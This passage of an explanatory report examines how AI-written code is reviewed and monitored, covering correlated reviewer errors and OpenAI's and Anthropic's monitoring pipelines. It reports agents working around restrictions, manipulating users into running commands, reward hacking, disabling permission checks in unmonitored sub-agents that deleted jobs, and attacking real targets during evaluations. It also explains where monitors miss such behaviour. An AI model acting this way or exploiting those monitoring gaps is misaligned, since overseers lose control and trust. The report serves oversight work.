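Reviewers can also spend most of their time on risky changes. If eight of the eighty changes affect high-risk files, such as permissions, payment code or oversight code, the reviewer can still give each of them 30 minutes. That leaves one hour for the other 72, or 50 seconds each, so the team is in effect relying on automatic checks for those.

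Anthropic says its Claude Code team uses this kind of triage, reserving human review for legal questions and security-sensitive code, but does not show that it works. Fung recommends tracking how quickly new staff become productive, how long pull requests take and how many commits Claude assisted, but none of these measures would reveal a harmful change that nobody read. He et al. provide some indirect evidence. As more changes bypassed human review, the number of reverts per developer rose, but the share of pull requests that were reverted did not. This suggests that a company can skip many reviews without raising the rate of obvious breakage per change, but it is not evidence that sorting changes by risk picks the right ones to skip.

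Sorting by file can also fail in predictable ways. One of the three guest-account changes moved guests into another group to simplify a menu, and a filter might well treat that as a harmless interface change. The list of high-risk files is itself oversight code, so a person should review any change that shortens it.

A team could test its triage by giving a slow review to a random sample of the changes it rated low-risk. If 5% of all those changes had unrequested side effects and a slow review always found them, a sample of 60 would still turn up none about 5% of the time. Finding none in 60 therefore makes rates much above 5% unlikely, but is only weak evidence against lower rates. The test would also miss the guest accounts, because each of those changes could pass a slow review on its own.

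## AI reviewers and the errors they share with the author

Teams that send only their riskiest changes to people increasingly use an AI reviewer for the rest. An AI reviewer is a language model, or several working together, that reads a pull request and comments on possible faults before the merge. It can point out problems that no test covers. But often the same model wrote the code, so the reviewer may overlook a fault for the same reason the author introduced it.

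### What an AI reviewer reads

The simplest AI reviewer reads only the lines that a change adds or removes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, started this way. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the results as very noisy, with vague suggestions and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The company now uses up to seven specialised reviewers, for areas such as security and documentation, and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are.

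Access to the whole codebase helps AI reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex agent. GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. In the export example, the changed lines show that a time limit went up. Searching the codebase can also show that every request on the server uses that limit, but not that the engineer asked about one button.

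To detect drift, an AI reviewer needs the original instruction, which reviewers often don't get. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the October 2026 post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team's AI reviewer compares each change with the codebase and with the intent stated in the pull request. If the agent that made the change also wrote that statement, the reviewer is checking the work against the agent's own reading of the request. A change titled "Raise server time limit" would then pass if it raised the limit, even if the human had asked for something else.

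OpenAI's reviewer has the same problem once it is in use. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), one of the people who built it said that it often has to guess what the developer intended. During training, OpenAI's automatic checks can receive extra information about the task, so they can test precisely whether a model followed its instructions. A company could give the reviewer it uses in daily work some of the same information by attaching the engineer's first request and later corrections from the session log.

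Reviewers may also read standing instructions. At Anthropic, one file describes the project and another describes what matters when reviewing a given part of the code. When the reviewer keeps raising the same problem, the team updates these files to stop it recurring. This keeps author and reviewer consistent, but a bad edit can mislead both. If an agent narrows the rule about which tests to run, as in the earlier example, a reviewer that reads the new rule will accept work that follows it. Anthropic recommends that a technical lead write the review policy and that merges require a code owner's approval. That would help if the owner must also approve changes to the policy.

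### The choice between missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer that reports every suspicion has high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of the real faults, but it also raises many false alarms. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, because developers bypass a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to score well on this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

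Suppose catching a fault saves 100 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If catching the fault would save only 10 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be right would only break even.

Gradual drift often consists of steps that look just as harmless. In the guest-account example, a reviewer that weighs each comment on its own has little reason to mention the two changes that gave guests the members' settings. It is most likely to catch the problem at the third change, which turns on exports for members, because if it has access to the codebase, it can look up who now counts as a member.

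The formula's result also depends on what the company counts as harm. If it counts only crashes and repair time, the formula gives no benefit for catching an unrequested change that works well. OpenAI lets developers adjust the reviewer through instructions, so a team could ask for more comments on scope or on high-risk files and accept the extra false alarms there.

### OpenAI's results on its own model's code

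OpenAI runs the reviewer on all its internal pull requests. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on agents' code as on people's.

A second test is more concerning. The researchers collected faults that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code and measured what share the reviewer found with different amounts of computing effort. The reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex-written code. With less computing effort, the share it found also fell faster for Codex-written code.

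Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so shared blind spots could explain the gap. The gap could also arise because the faults that remain in Codex's code are harder to find. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it could understate the problem because it includes only faults that somebody had noticed.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's Code Review sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel, has others verify what they find, and ranks the remaining findings by severity. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. Code Review found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of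 0.5. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25.

One problem it caught resembles the export example. An engineer made a one-line change to a live service, the kind people usually approve quickly, and Code Review warned that the change would break the service's login checks. The engineer later said they would not have caught this themselves.

The rise from 16% to 54% measures the share of changes that received comments, not how many faults the reviewers caught or missed. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but people may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it, and at OpenAI, code authors made no change after nearly half of the reviewer's comments. People can also be wrong about a comment. Trębacz described dismissing some of the reviewer's comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's investigation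 that the reviewer had been right.

The Claude Code team has since automated more of its review. Its reviewing agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts only the bugs that get enough votes. A change cannot merge until someone fixes each finding or gives a reason for dismissing it. A classifier then sorts the change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation or features that only staff can use, need no human approval; ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two. A second classifier can still send a change to a person when the first did not.

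From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by 20%. The lower rate is still good evidence that a smaller share of changes caused obvious trouble, but revert rates are a poor measure of gradual drift. The team also introduced several safeguards together, so AI review may not account for the whole drop.

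The team also tests the reviewer itself. It collected pull requests that had caused incidents or reverts, and engineers who knew the code confirmed each bug and its location. The team runs the reviewer on this collection every day and measures the effect of each change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model. This is a strong check because the answers came from real failures and human experts. But like OpenAI's test, it measures only how well the reviewer finds the kinds of faults that people have already discovered. User ratings of the reviewer's comments, which Anthropic uses to tune it, have a similar gap because users cannot rate a comment that the reviewer failed to make.

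InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights another claim in the account, that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head. Team members who want to understand part of it ask Claude to explain it. This is practical, but it means that Claude, which already writes and reviews the code, also explains it to anyone who wants to check the code or the review.

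### When review leads to unrequested changes

An agent can drift from the engineer's request while trying to satisfy a reviewer, even when the reviewer's comment is correct. The AI company Imbue (2026) found that agents fixing problems raised by Code Review often changed more than the comment called for and broke working code, a failure it calls overreach. In its experiment, long comments with full reasoning gave the fixing agent more room to overreach than short summaries did.

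Reviewers can also object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models do this more often. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges a reviewer by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and counts faults fixed and faults introduced separately.

False or trivial comments do more harm when the author is an agent, because it tends to act on all of them. One pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. The team found that about 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging were code that had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that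 needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. These numbers would also improve if the reviewer missed more bugs, so the team tracks its recall alongside the number of rounds.

### How much a second check adds

The 50-round review shows that a single pass can miss many faults, which is why teams run more than one check. How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Two checks are independent if one missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it too. If two independent checks each miss 20% of faults, 4% of faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

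If the misses are correlated, the share that both checks miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate of each check and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the rate at which independent checks would both miss a fault, and the second is what correlation adds. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so 12% of faults get past both checks, three times the 4% expected if the checks were independent. If ρ is 1, both checks miss exactly the same faults and the second adds nothing.

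An independent second check would catch 80% of the faults that the first check missed, the same share it catches of all faults. If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches only 40% of the faults the first missed, even though it still catches 80% of all faults. A company that measures each reviewer separately would not notice this drop.

By the same formula, a weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. An independent reviewer that misses 40% of faults would reduce the combined misses to 8%, compared with 12% for the stronger, correlated reviewer. But if the independent reviewer missed 80% of faults, 16% would get past both.

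Similarly, a reviewer should be judged by how often it misses the kinds of faults that its particular author makes. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) proposes a system that prevents agents from skipping required checks. It calculates an upper bound on the rate of unnoticed failures by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the checker's, with a weighting. That bound is only as reliable as the figure used for the checker's failure rate. If a reviewer misses 20% of faults in general but 60% of those that its own model tends to make, using the general rate for that model's code would understate unnoticed failures threefold.

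### Evidence that checks share errors

Long before language models, some safety-critical systems ran several versions of the same program, written by separate teams, and took a vote among the results. Software engineers hoped that the versions would have independent errors. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

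The individual programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. In a few cases, as many as eight failed together. The programmers had not copied from each other, but some parts of the problem were hard, and different people went wrong in the same places, sometimes through different mistakes. An AI reviewer from another company, or even a human reviewer, will therefore not be fully independent of the author.

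Language models have other reasons to make the same mistakes, such as overlapping training data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most answers even if they share no weaknesses. They found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

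*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A company that upgrades both its coding agent and its reviewer might therefore reduce the number of faults while making the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch. However, code review is quite different from answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect could be different too.

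Song tested review more directly. The materials were ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Reviewers from the same model and from three others then looked for the 150 errors:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by the author's model, in fresh sessions | 42.7% |
| One by the author's model and one by another model | 56.7% |

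A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Findings also overlapped more between two sessions of the same model (52%) than between different models (37–46%). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, did no better than the author's model. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a different reviewer does not help much if it misses too many faults.

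The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of shared blind spots, because the errors were planted rather than made by Claude. The results show that two different reviewers complement each other, but not whether Claude overlooks its own typical mistakes more than other models do. The study also has a single author, and its scoring relied partly on matching keywords. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, so they might not have come from the model.

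*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by a software developer who blogs as paddo, objects that all the AI reviewers in the Claude Code team's process are Claude, including the agents that vote. Real mistakes in the developer's own trials suggest that models repeat their errors. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed.

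The developer also checked logs of 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the system counted twice. About a quarter of its findings were wrong. The post acknowledges that these figures are rough. One large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 cases, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude decided which of the second model's findings were correct.

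The logs also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude. Anthropic's 50-round pull request shows that the same model can keep finding old bugs when it reviews code again, so any second review, even by Claude, might have produced some of the 29 successes. Song's experiment includes that comparison, but with planted errors. A future experiment could give one model's real mistakes to fresh sessions of that model and to equally capable models from other companies, then compare their recall. Until someone does this, we can reasonably expect a different model to help, but we can't estimate how much.

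*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a model may fail to flag the vulnerabilities it tends to write. It also points out that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, while a model may silently approve. It recommends that several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, all agree before a merge. This makes approval harder to get, but does not help with a fault that none of the reviewers can detect.

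### Tools that check the tools that built them

Shared errors are a particular problem when an AI model helps to build its own reviewer. Ken Thompson described an older version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into a form that a computer can run. An earlier version of the same compiler usually translates the compiler's own source code. Thompson showed that someone could tamper with a compiler so that it passed the tampering on to later versions, even though their source code looked clean.

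Reading the source code therefore would not show that the compiler is uncompromised. Inspecting the compiler with other tools it had built would not show this either, since those tools could be compromised too. The only solution is to check the compiler with something that does not depend on it.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to check a compiler for tampering. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, separately built compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. The investigator compares this final version with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler really came from that source code, and each compiler always gives the same output for the same input, the two should be identical. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is free of the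 same tampering.

AI-written oversight code can have this problem without any tampering. Suppose Claude writes the program that counts unreviewed changes, writes its tests and then reviews both. If Claude forgets changes that were merged and later reverted, the tests may omit them too, and the review may find nothing wrong. A check based on Wheeler's method would have a person or a different model write a second counter from the same specification, then run both on the same records. Any difference between the totals would show that at least one counter is wrong. A second, separately written program would probably also have exposed the faulty test program in Sion and April's experiment sooner.

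The method works less well on AI reviewers. Two good reviewers can make different comments on the same change, so disagreement does not prove that either is faulty. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it is for compilers, because models share errors for reasons unrelated to tampering. Disagreements still help decide what a person should read. If an AI reviewer from another company objects to a change that Claude approved, that change is a better use of ten minutes of a person's time than one picked at random.

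### Whether AI-built checks still make development safer

AI-built checks can be useful even if they aren't independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second check reduces the share of missed faults from 20% to 12%. Even a fresh session of the same model can help, as it did with the tests in Sion and April's experiment. A company that produces thousands of changes a day cannot have people read them all carefully, so a change that no AI reviews may not be reviewed at all.

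EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, has built a mathematical model that extends this argument to the long run. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems into two parts. Cooperative labour helps people oversee the next generation, while uncooperative labour makes the next generation harder to oversee. The uncooperative part includes accidental problems as well as deliberate ones. It starts at 5% of AI labour, and each new generation moves its share towards the amount that it contributes to new production. That amount is:

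(1 − O) × (L + kq)

Here q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. L is leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative systems produce by accident. O is the share of problems that developers have detected and fixed.

Suppose q and L are both 5% and k = 1. If developers have fixed 40% of problems, the uncooperative contribution is 0.6 × 10% = 6%, so the share grows. If they have fixed 60%, the contribution is 4%, so the share shrinks. This calculation leaves out human labour and any work that the fixes destroy. The outcome therefore depends on whether the checks keep up with the problems, which multiply as AI systems do more and as uncooperative systems get better at avoiding detection.

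AI help with the checks matters a great deal in this race because the model keeps human labour fixed while AI labour grows. If AI labour is ten times as large as human labour, 90% of it is cooperative, and people and AI are equally good at the work, refusing AI help would cut the production of new checks by nine tenths.

That supports using AI to build checks, but in the model's central estimate this is not enough. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. It could stay just under 10% if leakage were half EleutherAI's estimate, if uncooperative systems reproduced about 30% less effectively, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. EleutherAI concludes that developers are investing too little in safety.

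These numbers are useful for exploring the problem but not as a forecast. EleutherAI says it based several of the most important values on weak evidence. The model assumes that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems, which is not true today and makes the result more pessimistic. It also assumes that checks never wrongly suppress cooperative work. It measures the checks as a single quantity, with no separate term for blind spots they share with the systems they check. Adding ten monitors that all miss the same problems will raise O much less than adding ten that miss different ones.

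Adding AI-built checks helps, according to both the arithmetic and EleutherAI's model, but a company may use them to replace other checks. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of faults, independently, so that 4% get past both. If the company replaces the person with a second AI reviewer that also misses 20%, and the two AI reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 12% get past both, even though each change still has two reviewers who individually perform as well as before.

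Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review became much more common while human review became less common. The Claude Code team now aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be whoever submitted the change. The team watches revert and incident rates to check that this does no harm, but it has no automatic rule that brings human approvals back if those rates rise. Its engineers want such a rule in place before they let more changes merge without a person.

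## Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning

A monitor reads the session that produced a change, so it can compare the work with the original request, which code reviewers often don't see. In the export example, the session log contains both the engineer's request about one button and the edit that raised the time limit for the whole server.

### From a session log to a response

First, software logs each session. The log may include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

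A monitor then reads the logs, or a sample of them, and flags suspect behaviour. Many flags are false alarms, so a second model discards the common kinds. Another model summarises the sessions that remain. If a session is very long, that model can summarise each part and then summarise the summaries.

People read the summaries and open the full logs of the most worrying sessions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, says that staff report real problems on the company's internal messaging system. They may then reverse what the agent did, look for similar cases, tighten security or change how the company trains later models. They are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a major incident, and Anthropic has not tested how well its investigations work.

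Each step can lose cases. Suppose logging covers 95% of the sessions with serious drift, the monitor flags 90% of those, the filter keeps 80% of the flagged ones, and people recognise 90% of what reaches them. The whole process then catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 62%, of the sessions with serious drift. A company that quoted only the monitor's 90% recall would overstate how many it catches.

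### OpenAI's system

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It was monitoring 99.9% of the agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is fast enough to stop an agent from building on a mistake for days, but too slow to stop a single destructive command.

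The monitor caught agents working around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing messages meant to manipulate the user into running commands. OpenAI found no sabotage or deliberate underperformance. The agents were mostly too eager to get past obstacles to the user's goal, especially when the request inadvertently encouraged it. These are scope violations rather than goal drift, because the agents were still pursuing the assigned task.

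An agent's motive can be hard to infer from a log. In one case, an agent received the same question about the time hundreds of times, apparently from an automated process, and eventually began replying with instructions to delete files. The monitor flagged the session without having to determine why the agent did this. OpenAI attributed the replies to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

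The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. These may lack the usual restrictions, so they can carry a larger share of the risk than of the traffic. OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, along with others. This is an easy test to pass, since employees report only what they notice. A harder test would be to hide known problems in ordinary traffic and count how many the monitor finds.

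OpenAI reads each session several times with different monitors, including older models. This should help with errors that a monitor shares with the agent, although different models still share some errors.

Agents also work outside ordinary coding sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents had probably carried it out until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

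### Anthropic's system

Anthropic described its monitoring in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and again in April, in the update on Mythos Preview. The system grew considerably in between:

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that flags behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, as two separate monitors |
| What it reads | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | From the most common agent tools and most staff: all output with written reasoning, plus a 25% sample of actions together with their prompts |
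| Volume of flags | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of what each monitor reads |
| Sessions that researchers read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |

A 25% sample of actions reaches more than 25% of sessions, because a session contains many actions and the monitor looks at the session if it draws any one of them. If it draws actions independently, its chance of missing a short session of ten actions is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The same monitor sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which agents use tools. At that rate, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of missing a session of ten actions and an 82% chance of missing one of 100. The monitor that reads only the agent's output covered 5% of such traffic that included written reasoning.

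These monitors read sessions after the fact. Claude Code also asks users to approve unfamiliar commands before it runs them, but Anthropic found this check weak even against commands that only looked relevant to the request. People stop looking closely because nearly all the commands they see are harmless. A majority of users had also switched on automatic approval for code changes and simple commands. The monitor's later check therefore matters more than it would if people read each command.

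In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the monitoring had expanded again, to cover most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Rare problems and false alarms

Serious drift is probably rare, and rarity makes even an accurate monitor's warnings unreliable. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and 10 of them contain serious drift. A monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 sessions without serious drift.

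Only 9 of the 109 flagged sessions, or about 8%, contain serious drift. If a reviewer has time to read 30 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random, those 30 will include about 2.5 true cases on average. There is about a 5% chance that they include none, and the reviewer might then conclude that the monitor produces only false alarms.

Adding a filter can help more than improving the monitor. Anthropic's second stage removes 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. In a small test, researchers put five staged problem sessions into a day's traffic, and four were still flagged at the end. If a filter in the example removed 95% of the false alarms and kept four fifths of the true cases, about 7 true cases and 5 false alarms would remain, few enough for one person to read, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 72%. Five sessions are also too few to estimate reliably what share of true cases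 the filter keeps, since one that kept only a third could still get four out of five by luck.

Real monitors may produce many more false alarms than the one in the example. Anthropic's monitors flag about 1% of what they read, though they assess single exchanges, not whole sessions. If the monitor in the example flagged 1% of innocent sessions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 30 flagged sessions picked at random would have only a one-in-four chance of including any of the 9 true cases.

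These numbers depend on what counts as drift. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions contain something minor, such as an unrequested change to a setting. A monitor looking for these changes with the original error rates would flag 900 true cases and 99 false ones. Most of its warnings would be right, but nobody could read about a thousand of them carefully. For minor drift, it may be more useful to report a count by team or type of task and have people read a sample to check that the count is reliable.

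### What the monitors catch in tests

To measure recall, researchers need sessions in which they already know that something went wrong. Such sessions are rare in real use, so they mostly stage them. In February, Anthropic reported that its monitor caught between 91% and 100% of the staged problems in four sets, but it had not tested the filter or the process as a whole. The April tests were harder and more varied. These are some of the results for the newer monitors:

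| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Single pieces of invented reasoning about harmful actions | 72% |
| Real sessions with reckless behaviour or security risks | 5 of 7 |
| Hard cases from a public benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 tokens of harmless work before and after | 32% |

The last three rows matter most for drift in long sessions. The suspect behaviour was the same in each, and only the amount of harmless work around it changed. Anthropic says the final row is less like its own system, because its monitor reads a session many times as the work progresses rather than waiting for the end. Prepending harmless work to Anthropic's own test set had much less effect, and recall was still 87% after 400,000 tokens. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on the material, and a company would need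 to test it on sessions like its own.

A monitor can also flag a problem that a later stage discards. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this happened because the second stage focuses on a few routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or stealing a model. Anthropic wants the pipeline to surface clear violations of user intent too, but as built it would tend to discard the ordinary drift that most affects a codebase.

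Anthropic regularly changes the filters in this second stage without measuring the effect on recall. Each change may remove a real nuisance, but unmeasured changes can also cause control drift in a monitoring system, and a steady number of summaries each week would hide it.

During training, Anthropic uses separate monitors, which detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. The monitors were unreliable when a model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check. Such work can look like ordinary progress, and a monitor needs information about the whole task to detect what is missing.

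Monitors need a check that does not rely on their own flags. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading logs from training and automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of those logs at random or by searching for particular text, and found few important problems that the models scoring the logs had missed. Reading logs at random is an inefficient way to find rare cases, but it is one of the few ways to learn what a monitor misses.

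### Sessions that no monitor read

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covers events up to July 15 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). In one incident it disclosed, out-of-date instructions led an agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. These agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis on ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic learned of these agents from the damage, not from its monitors.

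Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. A safer delete command would address a mistake about which jobs belonged to the agent, but if it knowingly deleted other people's work, the same problem may appear elsewhere. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. But according to ai.rud.is, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

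A second gap was in evaluations. In April, Anthropic said that its main monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, or most evaluations. That month, a Claude model being tested for cybersecurity skills attacked a real target. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The company began reviewing its evaluation logs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, and found three incidents in all.

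In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026), a blogger who follows AI, uses this delay to question Anthropic's claim that it would notice if a model began to misbehave widely. The objection is fair for the places that no monitor covered, but weaker for everyday coding, where coverage was much better. Logs were useful even without a monitor, because Anthropic could still read the old sessions once it had a reason to look, which it could not do for the agent that deleted the jobs.

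Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its description of two newer models, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It has also added an automatic classifier to those evaluations. For several weeks it paused the higher-risk environments in which it trains unreleased models, and then it added a similar classifier to them.

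### What written reasoning adds

Most of these monitors read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions, because actions alone are often ambiguous. Suppose an agent lowers the number of rows that the export test expects, as in the earlier example. The same edit is probably legitimate if the agent's reasoning mentions a decision to leave out twelve dummy accounts, but probably reward hacking if it mentions that the missing rows are too hard to find.

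OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much this helps. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, which depends on both the monitor and the agent. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
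- In a process evaluation, they use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to identify which one the agent used.
- In an outcome evaluation, they can check some property of the result independently, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning or the actions.

The main score is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that reaches 90% and 99.9% scores 0.899. If its false positive rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the score only falls to 0.891, but false alarms in the example with 100,000 sessions rise from 100 to 1,000. A good monitorability score is therefore evidence that the reasoning contains the right information, but not that a company can act on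 the monitor's flags.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, and helped more when it could see the agent's reasoning. But monitorability was very low on one set of tasks, which tested whether a monitor could detect an agent trying to please the user.

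OpenAI also tried asking agents follow-up questions after they finished, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The answers helped only a little, but the reasoning the agents wrote before answering helped more. The agents were less open with the user than in their private reasoning. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A company could keep the cost down by using this method only on flagged sessions.

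### When the reasoning misleads

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove its behaviour. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture, and cites studies in which models omitted unflattering information. But it argues that when a task requires many reasoning steps that depend on each other, a model will usually have to write them down. A model can leave a topic out of its written reasoning, but then it cannot think about that topic in much depth.

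Some evidence supports this. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes, and its success rate was lower on longer ones. Mythos Preview did no worse on maths when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was apparently not relying on a hidden code in the wording. Models get some benefit from meaningless filler text, such as a repeated "1 2 3", which gives them extra computation without visible reasoning. Anthropic considers filler text much weaker than ordinary reasoning because the model cannot use it to build each step on the last.

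The narrower claim is more useful against elaborate plots than against everyday drift. An agent doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to raise a time limit for the whole server or skip a rule about running tests, so it could do either without writing anything that a monitor would flag.

Honest reasoning can also mislead a monitor. If an agent misreads a request, its reasoning will describe a sensible plan for the wrong task. A monitor that reads the plan first may judge each action against it, much as a code reviewer may check a change only against the agent's description. The monitor should compare the actions with the user's messages and treat the reasoning as evidence of why they differ.

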